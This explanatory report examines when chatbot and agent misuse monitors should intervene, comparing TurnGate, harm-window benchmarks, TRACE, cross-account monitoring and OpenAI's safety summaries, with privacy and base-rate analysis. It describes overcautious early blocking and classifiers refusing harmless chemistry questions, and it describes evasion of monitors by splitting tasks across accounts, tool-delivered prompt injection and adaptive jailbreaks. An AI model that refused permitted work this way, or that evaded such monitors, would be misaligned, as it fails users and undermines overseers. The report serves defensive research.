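Reading a whole conversation may show that it was harmful, but a chatbot has to decide whether to send each reply before it knows what comes next. If a detector stopped Paul at his first message, a general question about people-search sites, it would also stop Ruth and many other harmless people who ask the same thing. Stopping him at his fifth message would be too late, because he would already know when Laura's shift ends. A test that only checks whether the detector recognised Paul's conversation as harmful would count it as correct in both cases, so a separate test is needed to measure whether it stopped him at the right message.

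Judging whether help has become harmful gets easier as a conversation continues, because each message adds evidence. Zhang and colleagues say the ideal is to stop at exactly the right turn, but their statistical guarantee covers only stopping too late, which is unsafe. It does not cover stopping too early, which they consider overcautious.

### Earlier work on timely warnings

Researchers worked on early warnings before chatbots were common. In eRisk, a series of research competitions that began in 2017, competitors built systems that processed people's social media posts in order and flagged signs of depression, and later of self-harm, as early as possible. One of its main scores barely penalised a correct flag made after a few posts, but penalised one made after more than a set number of posts almost as heavily as a missed case. Researchers who tried to detect online grooming during a chat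 also penalised late flags.

These scores did not penalise a correct flag for coming too soon. That makes sense for detecting self-harm risk, because the person is at risk from the first post and the aim is to offer help. It makes less sense for a chatbot, because its early replies may be harmless even when the user has a harmful aim.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also rewards early flags. It defines the compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of three classifiers judge the chatbot's reply harmful. The detection lead is the number of turns from the first flag to that point. If the chatbot first complies at turn 5, a flag at turn 3 has a lead of 2 and a flag at turn 6 has a lead of −1.

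The detector adds up risk scores from turn to turn, using a 1954 statistical method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. When the total is ambiguous, a small model simulates several continuations of the conversation, some with hostile messages and some with harmless ones. The detector raises an alarm if the hostile continuations would push the risk much higher than the harmless ones.

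On three collections of jailbreaks, the detector's average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns, and it flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five guard models that judged each turn separately had negative leads, so on average they flagged the conversation only after the chatbot had complied. But a detector could get the highest possible lead by flagging every harmful conversation at turn 1, and the problem would show up only in its false positive rate. Paul's conversation might have no compliance point, because a classifier would probably not judge the time a work shift ends to be harmful content.

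### The closure turn

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, also treat blocking too early as a mistake. Their detector, TurnGate, sits between the chatbot and the user. After the chatbot drafts a reply, TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the user's new message and the draft. It then either passes the draft to the user or blocks it and ends the conversation with a refusal.

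The right moment to block depends on a sufficiency test. Let *x*ₜ stand for everything TurnGate reads at turn *t*, and *g* for the user's harmful aim. Then

Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1 if *x*ₜ contains enough information for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 if it does not.

The closure turn, *t*\*, is the first turn at which Suff equals 1. If that never happens, *t*\* is infinite, as in harmless conversations and harmful ones in which the user never gets enough information.

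The closure turn depends on the chatbot's replies, so two users can send identical messages and reach it at different times. Paul's fourth turn may be the closure turn if the chatbot tells him when the evening shift ends, but it isn't if the chatbot says that shifts vary and that it doesn't know Laura's. A detector that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish these cases.

TurnGate's objective rewards leaving a harmless conversation alone and blocking a harmful one exactly at *t*\*. It penalises blocking a harmless conversation, missing the closure turn, and blocking too early. The early penalty is

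*c* × (1 − φ),

where *c* is the full cost of an early block and φ is the share of the conversation's value that the user had already received. Shen and colleagues use three versions of φ. The strictest sets it to 0 for every early block. The linear version divides the turn of the block by the closure turn, and the third squares that fraction.

The paper gives the rewards and penalties only as symbols, so the values in this example are invented. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a miss loses 2, and the full penalty for an early block is 1. The closure turn is 5, and φ is linear.

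| First block | Outcome | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 | Early | −1 × (1 − 3/5) | −0.4 |
| Turn 5 | On time | Full reward | +1 |
| Turn 6 | Missed | Full cost of a miss | −2 |

The block at turn 3 would score −0.64 with the squared version of φ and −1 with the strictest version.

With penalties like these, a detector scores better on average if it blocks early when the closure turn is uncertain. Suppose it gives turns 4 and 5 equal probability of being the closure turn. If it blocks at turn 4, it scores either 1 or −0.2, an average of 0.4. If it waits until turn 5, it scores either −2 or 1, an average of −0.5. Blocking at turn 4 is therefore better, even though it will be too early half the time.

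### How the researchers made the conversations

Training a detector requires conversations with known closure turns. Shen and colleagues started with 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests about chemistry and cybersecurity. An AI system playing the user pursued each request over several turns, and after each reply a language model judged whether the chatbot had given enough. The researchers generated 20 conversations per request, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones.

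A second language model then checked the labels. To confirm a label, it had to classify the information as sufficient at the closure turn and insufficient one turn earlier. This makes the labels more consistent, but both models can still make the same mistake about what an attacker needs.

The harmless dialogues are hard negatives because their starting requests share technical terms with the harmful ones. One is an academic conversation about the sociology of drug trafficking. Three other detectors each blocked it at a different turn, while TurnGate let it finish. Shen and colleagues chose this example to show their system's strengths, so the overall results are better evidence.

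TurnGate is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned from turns labeled "pass" or "block", with more weight on decisions where a mistake would be more serious. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it based on when it blocked.

### TurnGate's results

The harmful test conversations end at the closure turn, so no detector could block one at a later turn. A miss therefore means the detector never blocked the conversation.

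| Detector | Blocked on time | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless dialogues left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reads messages and replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reads only the user's messages | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

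Llama Guard blocked almost no dialogues, so it missed nearly all the harmful ones. The model trained on whole-dialogue labels missed fewer harmful dialogues than TurnGate but blocked 39.1% of the harmless ones. Its labels marked which conversations were harmful but not the turn at which they became harmful, so its training didn't teach it to wait for that turn before blocking.

The GPT-5.2 monitor that read the replies missed far more than the one that did not, but the two also had different instructions. The first had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content, and the second whether all the user's requests together pointed to a harmful aim. The comparison therefore does not show how much reading the replies helps.

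TurnGate stopped 82.3% of harmful dialogues by the closure turn, but only about half of those blocks came at that turn. Its scores imply that the average early block came 46% of the way there. Reinforcement learning seems to have had the effect we would expect from the invented penalties. It reduced misses from 37.9% to 17.7% and raised blocks at the closure turn from 34.3% to 41.4%, but early blocks also rose from 27.8% to 40.9%. Early blocks therefore account for about two thirds of the reduction in misses.

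Blocking a harmful user earlier than safety requires matters because harmless users may send the same opening messages. The harmless dialogues in this test start from different requests from the harmful ones, so they do not directly show what would happen to someone like Ruth, whose messages are nearly the same as Paul's. The test set also covers only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless requests, since many of its dialogues are versions of the same conversation.

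TurnGate did worse in a field it had not trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of harmful dialogues, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. When they trained it only on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41.2% instead of 11.8%, and it blocked 26.1% of harmless dialogues instead of 2.6%. Questions about someone's working hours are much further from either field than the two fields are from each other.

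Other tests were more encouraging. On requests from three existing benchmarks, TurnGate lowered the success rate of attacks in 10 of 12 categories, including one for physical harm. Without further training, it also worked with another company's chatbot model.

Shen and colleagues then tested TurnGate against an automated adversary that adapted to the replies it received. The adversary achieved its aim in 26% of cases with the smallest number of attempts and in just under 68% with five times as many. TurnGate did better than the other defences they tested, the best of which let the adversary succeed in about 77% of cases with the larger number of attempts. TurnGate therefore slows a determined adversary but often fails to stop one.

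### The harm window

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as web search or email and reading the results before it decides what to do next. It can do harm itself, rather than only give information. For agents, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) replaces the single closure turn with a harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the harmful goal. A detector gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

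One of their examples is a simulated agent that helps a user steal a company's financial data. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. At message 68, it sends the stolen data to the user's contact. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is early, because an unsent draft has not harmed anyone, and a flag at message 71 is late, because the agent has already sent the data.

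The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. In some harmful transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests. In the other harmful ones, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads. The rest are harmless controls and transcripts in which the agent refuses.

### Why a high AUC can hide bad timing

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, and most separated harmful from harmless transcripts well. The usual measure of this separation is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful transcripts caught against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

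Suppose two harmful transcripts score 9 and 6, and two harmless ones score 7 and 2. The harmful transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript, so the AUC is 0.75. Each transcript's score is the highest score the monitor gave at any point, so AUC does not measure timing. The 9 counts the same whether it came at the first message or the last.

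Pramod and colleagues report these results for four monitors based on the same model, on tasks that a user had split into several requests. The last two columns show results when each monitor can flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| Monitor | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
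| Reads everything and judges the overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out passages and then judges those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Even the monitor with the best timing of the four put its first flag inside the window less than half the time. These timing results are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for the test. With thresholds chosen on separate transcripts, the share of flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

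Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often at preparatory steps that had not yet caused harm. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Many companies would welcome a flag at that point, because it would stop the agent before it acted. When Pramod and colleagues allowed flags up to four messages before the window, the shares rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they compared. The strict definition therefore explains some of the apparent failure, but not all of it.

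Timing was much easier when a malicious instruction came through a tool. The monitor that judged the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985 and put its first flag inside the window 94.9% of the time, though the window was typically only two messages long. The instruction arrived all at once, so there was a clear moment when the agent began to follow it. The monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of only 0.521. In the harmless transcripts for this test, the agent also read a malicious instruction but refused to follow it.

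Refusals also caused problems for the monitors that judged actions. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent refused at its first harmful step. With most underlying models, these monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies. Those flags are mistakes if the purpose is to stop harmful actions, but they could be useful to a company that wants to know which users asked for such actions.

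### Judging when intent becomes apparent

*TRACE*, the scoring scheme for multi-turn conversations, places the shift at the point where the user's intent becomes clear. The scheme is part of the chatbot's training. Before it replies, the chatbot works out the strongest harmless and strongest harmful interpretations of the conversation and rates how plausible each one is from 1 to 10. It then chooses a risk score, which determines how it responds.

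| Score | The conversation so far | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive, but credibly harmless | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading in a harmful direction, but a helpful reply need not contain anything harmful | Answer in general terms |
| 4 | Disguised, and a helpful reply would have to contain harmful material | Decline or redirect |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline or redirect |

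The middle score makes small timing errors less serious. If the chatbot flags the conversation one turn too soon, the user gets a more general answer instead of a refusal. Training also penalizes a score one level too low twice as much as a score one level too high.

Across seven jailbreak methods, attacks on the trained chatbot succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% for the best rival defence and 74.9% with no defence. The trained chatbot still fully answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless prompts, almost the same share as before training, while that rival defence answered only 53.1%. The test used only single prompts, so it does not show how the chatbot would respond to Ruth by her fifth message.

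The chatbot's responses changed during a conversation, as the scheme intends. In the jailbreak attempts, it answered fully in 97% of cases at turn 1 and declined in 76% by turn 7, which suggests that it uses evidence from earlier turns. But neither these figures nor the attack success rates can show whether it became cautious at the right turn in each conversation.

### Three definitions applied to Paul and Ruth

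TurnGate defines the shift by sufficient information, the harm window by the agent's commitment, and *TRACE* by apparent intent. These definitions give different answers in the invented example.

| Definition | When the shift happens for Paul | When it happens for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | Turn 4, if the reply says when Laura's shift ends | Never, because she has no harmful aim |
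| Agent's commitment | Never in these five turns | Never |
| Apparent intent | Turn 5, or turn 4 on a more suspicious reading | Ideally never, but a detector might wrongly choose turn 5 |

Under the first definition, Paul and Ruth can receive almost identical replies and still have different closure turns, because the sufficiency test uses the harmful aim, *g*. The researchers know *g* because they wrote it into the conversation. TurnGate is not given *g* and has to infer from the conversation whether such an aim exists. So although the definition is clear, applying it to Paul at turn 4 means judging his intent before he has revealed much of it.

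The harm window never opens in Paul's conversation, because the labelling instructions do not count looking up public information, such as a neighbourhood description or published shift times, as harm. If Paul then used an agent and asked it in a sixth message to contact Laura under a false name, the window would open when the agent agreed, two turns after he had learned when she leaves work. The harm window suits agents that act for a user, but it misses operational collaboration that consists only of information.

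Intent becomes clearest at turn 5, when Paul writes that Laura ruined his life. On the *TRACE* scale, that message would probably score 3 rather than 4 because a sympathetic reply need not contain anything harmful. If he then asked another question about her evening, the score could rise to 4. This definition is similar to the legal question of what a human helper knew, but in Paul's case a detector using it would act one turn too late to withhold the useful reply.

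In the Florida case, the definitions point to turns much further apart in time. Intent arguably became apparent when Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at his own university. The closure turn was probably one of his last questions, more than two hours later. The harm window never opened, because ChatGPT only answered questions. A system that acted on intent could have intervened more than two hours earlier, but on much weaker evidence.

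The choice of definition can also change how good a detector looks. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop conversations either before the first harmful reply or before the chatbot answered the first malicious message, allowing 5% of harmless conversations to be stopped each time. On jailbreaks based on human testers' messages, the best version let a harmful reply through in 19.8% of conversations, but in 61.6% it failed to stop the conversation before the chatbot answered the first malicious message. The second task was harder partly because the detector could not read the reply it was judging. On jailbreaks written by AI models, the two rates were nearly equal.

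### Sufficient for whom?

Shen and colleagues define sufficiency for "a capable actor", but people start with different knowledge. Paul already knows which hospital Laura works at, so the end of her shift may be all he needs. A stranger would first have to find out where she works, so his closure turn would come later. A colleague who works the same shift already knows both facts, so by this logic the colleague had sufficient information before the conversation began. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn can vary with the attacker's knowledge and with the model that judges it, and they describe their labels as estimates.

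The FBI study of active shooters found that many attackers already know the place they attack. If a company set its threshold for such people, the closure turn would often come very early, when a conversation contains little evidence of intent. A threshold set for people who don't know the place would disturb fewer harmless users but let people like Paul get what they need.

The opposite problem arises with technical tasks. Information that is enough for an expert may be of little use to a beginner. In the laboratory trial, novices mostly failed even with help from AI models. Setting the threshold for experts would therefore mean refusing many users who could not have done anything dangerous with the reply.

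Sufficiency also differs from uplift because the sufficiency test ignores what the user could have found elsewhere. The fourth turn can be Paul's closure turn even if the hospital publishes its shift times, though a company that cared only about uplift might still answer the question.

Even for one person, the closure turn depends on the aim. If Paul means to wait outside the hospital, it may be turn 4. If he means to go to Laura's home, it may be turn 2, provided the reply includes her address. The labeler has to assume an aim first, though in a real conversation Paul may not have chosen one.

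Language models made most of these judgements in the research. They decided when information was sufficient for TurnGate, when agents first committed to harm, and what risk scores to give the *TRACE* training conversations. Pramod and colleagues checked 40 of their labels with a model from another company, and the two models chose exactly the same message in 27 cases. The models disagreed mainly about whether an action was concretely harmful, not about when it took place. Threat assessors or people who work with abuse victims might give better answers for a conversation like Paul's, but they would also have to agree on what counts as harm before they could say when it began.

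## What if the evidence is spread over several conversations or accounts?

Suppose Paul tells a chatbot on Monday that Laura ruined his life and that he wants to hurt her. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks when the evening shift ends at the hospital. A detector that reads only Thursday's chat has only that question to judge, and it could also come from a man picking up his wife from work. Better training or a stricter threshold can't separate the two men, because the evidence that distinguishes them is in Monday's chat. Even TurnGate, which reads the whole conversation, wouldn't have Monday's messages when it judged Thursday's question.

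A detector with access to Monday's conversation could also act in time, because Paul now shows his hostility three days before he asks about the shift.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI described a partial solution that it calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter later in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT uses a note only when it bears on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for "a limited time" but does not say how long. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI does not intend them to personalise answers or act as a general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long to take it into account.

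After Monday's conversation, a note might record that Paul said he wanted to hurt his former partner, Laura. When he asked on Thursday about the shift, ChatGPT would have that note and could withhold the time and try to calm him. A note could also help Ruth if it recorded that Martin had beaten her, since her questions about him would then look like self-protection. OpenAI has not made clear whether the notes include reassuring facts as well as worrying ones.

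OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response, but it published only the improvements.

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% | 39% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the summaries, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully.

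The missing baselines are a bigger problem. A relative improvement of 52% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% of cases to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the old rate was at most 66% (100 ÷ 1.52) if the improvement is relative, or at most 48% if it is in percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed in at least a third of these test cases.

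OpenAI did not publish the test conversations either, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained open threats or quiet questions like Paul's. It also did not publish a false positive rate. It reports that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with the summaries and those written without them, but most everyday chats would never lead to a summary. The people most likely to receive one by mistake are those who discuss violence for good reasons, as Ruth might.

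### What a mistake in a summary could do

OpenAI also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, which OpenAI takes to mean that they were generally accurate. But very different sets of scores could produce the same factuality average. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, about two thirds of the summaries could have scored 4 and the rest 5, which would mean many small flaws, or about one in six could have scored 1 and the rest 5.

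Suppose Ruth writes that Martin threatened to kill her, but the note records that she talked about killing Martin. The note would be highly relevant to safety but wrong. If she later asked where he works, ChatGPT might refuse to help, and she wouldn't know why. Within one conversation, the chatbot still has her original words and she can correct a misunderstanding. OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct these notes, so the mistake could affect her until the note expires.

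A summary can also fail by leaving something out. If the note on Monday's conversation omits Paul's wish to hurt Laura, his question on Thursday looks ordinary again. A note attached to one account also would not help if the user switched to another, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

### Grouping requests from many accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares requests across accounts. They tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks that an AI system had split among several accounts so that each part looked harmless.

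The monitor works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a new request in its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the conversation into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar conversations have similar numbers. It adds the conversation to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
3. Each group stores its most suspicious entries. The system asks for a second reading if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set total.
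4. In the second reading, a language model judges the new request together with the most suspicious entries in the group, then allows or refuses it.

Adding the scores lets several weak signals count together. For example, a monitor might refuse any request that scores above 0.8 and reread a group when its three highest scores total more than 1.2. If three accounts in a group sent requests that scored 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, each request would pass alone, but their total of 1.3 would lead the monitor to reread the group.

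Grouping also saves time. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 1,000 groups, the system compares a new one with 1,000 group averages instead of with every earlier conversation. Comparing every pair of conversations would take about five billion comparisons, far too many to repeat for each request.

Because few requests need a second reading, a company could use a stronger model for it. But in the tests, the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, did both readings, so the improvement came from giving the model more evidence.

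### How much the monitor gains

Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, taken mainly from records of people using coding agents and web assistants. They compared their monitor with a standard one that read each conversation separately. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
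|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, less strict threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation, less strict threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The new monitor detected attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison with 100 times as much harmless traffic, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection instead of 37.2. This measure counts a missed attack as detected at its end, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer attacks.

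The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The rest were slower because they needed the second reading. Some of these would come from harmless users whose requests resembled suspicious ones.

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage over the standard monitor persists but narrows when harmless traffic grows very large. The table shows the monitor's task getting harder. With 10 times as much harmless traffic, it could catch roughly 85% of attacks while refusing about 3% of harmless conversations, but with 100 times as much, catching the same share meant refusing 4.3%. The table doesn't directly show the advantage narrowing, because the share of harmless conversations refused also changes from row to row. A popular chatbot probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

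Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. They found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a group's memory for too long and cause many false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and passing only the most suspicious entries to the second reading. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused similar attempts across accounts. It was more likely to flag a harmful request when it also had related material from other conversations. Adding material from the same conversation helped too, but only up to several thousand words.

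The monitor would be less suited to Paul's case because it groups requests by subject. His question about a hospital shift would probably be grouped with similar questions from nurses, their families and perhaps Ruth, none of whom has anything to do with his plan. If a few other users in the group had written something hostile, their messages could make Ruth look more suspicious too. Brown and colleagues tested only cybersecurity tasks, where the separate requests were parts of the same attack.

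### Who keeps the conversations?

Connecting Thursday's question with Monday's threat requires a record of Monday's conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic have handled this differently for business customers, some of whom had been promised that the companies would store nothing.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required these customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days if they use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags them, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its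 systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Conversations flagged by mistake can therefore also be kept longer.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers keep the conversations on their own computers or encrypt them with keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a possible problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive's example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

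OpenAI's approach protects privacy better, but its staff can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the alarm was correct. They have to rely on the signal or on whatever the customer chooses to share. Axios quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said it expected its own rule to be unpopular but considered it "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position. Its *Covered Models* describes a system, due to roll out in stages from autumn 2026, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Some customers can use the models without storage in the meantime.

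Neither arrangement would change much for Paul if he used an ordinary personal account, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans and OpenAI's new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. The 30-day period also shows how hard it is to choose a limit. It would cover all of Ikner's questions on the last morning in the Florida case, but not the months of alleged warnings in the Tumbler Ridge case.

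### The privacy cost

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), an American digital rights group, argues that when a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and people involved in lawsuits will eventually ask for it. EFF cites how to escape an abusive relationship as an example of a sensitive question. Someone who fears that a company will keep such questions and pass them on may not ask them. EFF wants companies to limit the data available to the police, contest bulk demands in court, warn users before handing anything over, and publish the number of requests they receive.

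EFF is particularly worried about "reverse" warrants, which require a company to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase or was near a certain place. A monitor that sorts conversations by subject could make these warrants easier to fulfil, since the company would already have grouped people who asked about the same thing. The American Civil Liberties Union has objected to a similar use of AI outside chatbots in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025), which criticises a number-plate camera company for using AI to generate suspicion from drivers' movements. The monitor built by Brown and colleagues only refuses requests, which is much less serious than reporting someone to the police, but it also bases suspicion on patterns in what many people do.

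Official demands for chatbot data seem fairly rare so far. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content between January and June 2026, and 620 for other data. EFF expects demand to grow and argues that the Constitution already requires police to get a warrant for chat logs, but the law may be less settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that protection may depend on how far courts apply a rule that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others.

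Canadians had a similar argument after Tumbler Ridge. Michael Geist, a law professor quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that he saw no significant difference with chatbots. Canada's privacy commissioner told Global News that the government can both protect people from imminent harm and respect their privacy if it sets appropriate thresholds. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *New report warns against government-controlled Artificial Intelligence in Canada* objects to a proposal to make companies store metadata, such as who used a service and when, for up to a year. The group fears the authorities could use it to build detailed profiles of people's interests and associations.

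Stored conversations can also be transferred to another company. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI could lead to the sale of users' chats. The chatbot had told users who asked that it would not share their conversations without permission.

For violence against a particular person, safety summaries seem easier to justify than comparisons across accounts. A summary uses only what Paul himself wrote and stores much less than a full conversation. His wish to hurt Laura makes his later question about her shift much more worrying. Comparing accounts means judging him partly by what strangers wrote, and nobody has shown that this helps detect such a plan.

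But a short note can do more damage than the messages behind it. If Ruth and Martin went to court over custody of a child, a sentence recording that she had talked about killing Martin would be easy to find and quote, even if it was wrong. Deleting notes quickly would reduce that risk, but deletion on schedule isn't guaranteed. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that an official request to preserve data can override a user's decision to delete a chat. Such a request could presumably preserve a safety summary too.

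## How many innocent users would be flagged?

Very few conversations with a chatbot involve planning a crime, so even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent users than dangerous ones. Many published tests hide this problem because they contain about as many harmful conversations as harmless ones. How many of a company's flagged users are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all its conversations that involve real planning.

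### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 10 million conversations, and 10 of them involve real planning. A detector catches 90% of the real cases (its recall) and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. A second check of the flagged conversations keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

| | Real planning | Innocent | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
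| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flags after the first check | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Flags after the second check | about 8 | about 100 | about 1 in 13 |

If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then after the first check

share of flags that are real = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, this is roughly *rp* ÷ *f*. Raising the recall to 100% would therefore improve the share only from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 1,000, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value would improve it to about 1 in 110. The odds calculation for Paul used the same arithmetic for a single user.

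The second check may be less effective than the example assumes. If one model misclassifies a novelist's conversation as a plan, another may well do the same. If the second check still flagged 10% of the false cases, 1,000 innocent conversations would remain, and only about 1 flag in 125 would be correct.

Anthropic's two-stage system for detecting misuse related to weapons of mass destruction shows that a second check can dismiss about 99% of what it receives. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the first check in one version passed on about 10% of exchanges. Many of those were probably easy to dismiss. A first check that flags only 0.1% of exchanges leaves harder cases for the second.

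The invented base rate may also be too high. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion queries a day. If the average conversation contains five queries, that is 500 million conversations, and a base rate of one in a million would mean 500 real plans every day. That seems far too many for mass shootings, though perhaps not for all kinds of stalking and assault. With a base rate of one in 100 million, the two checks together would leave about 1,200 innocent users flagged for every real planner.

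### Blocking, reviewing and calling the police

A chatbot has to block a reply within seconds, so it must rely on automatic checks. The first check alone would block an answer in one of every 1,000 innocent conversations, and using both checks would reduce that to one in 100,000. Many companies could accept either rate if the blocked answers were unimportant.

Human review takes much more time. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the flags from the first check would take about 830 hours, and reviewing those left after the second would take nine. At 500 million conversations a day, even the second check would leave about 5,400 flags, enough work for 56 full-time reviewers. A large company could pay for that, but its staff would read the private conversations of about 5,000 innocent people every day.

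If every remaining flag were reported to the police, 12 out of 13 reports would be about innocent users. Suppose reviewers dismissed 95 of the 100 innocent users and kept six of the eight real planners. The police would then receive 11 reports, five of them about innocent people, and would not hear about four of the original 10 planners.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that would be roughly one referral per billion queries, so OpenAI reports very few of its users. But we can't tell from the number of referrals how many of the people reported were planning anything.

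A mistaken report could expose an innocent user to criminal charges. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, though her case may not be a false alarm.

### Measured false alarms

Real false positive rates vary widely with the subject of the conversation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block information about chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry from WildChat, half of them with several turns, the chatbot itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

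The classifiers therefore added about nine times as many refusals among people asking about chemistry as among users in general. A few of these refusals may have been justified, because the researchers chose the conversations by subject and do not describe checking that each was harmless. But the classifiers also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26% in a much harder set. An early version, which Anthropic built to be as hard to defeat as possible, refused about 44% of all traffic.

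Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at advanced chemistry. Better models should reduce these errors. They would help less with Paul and Ruth, whose messages are nearly identical, because the classifier lacks information about the user.

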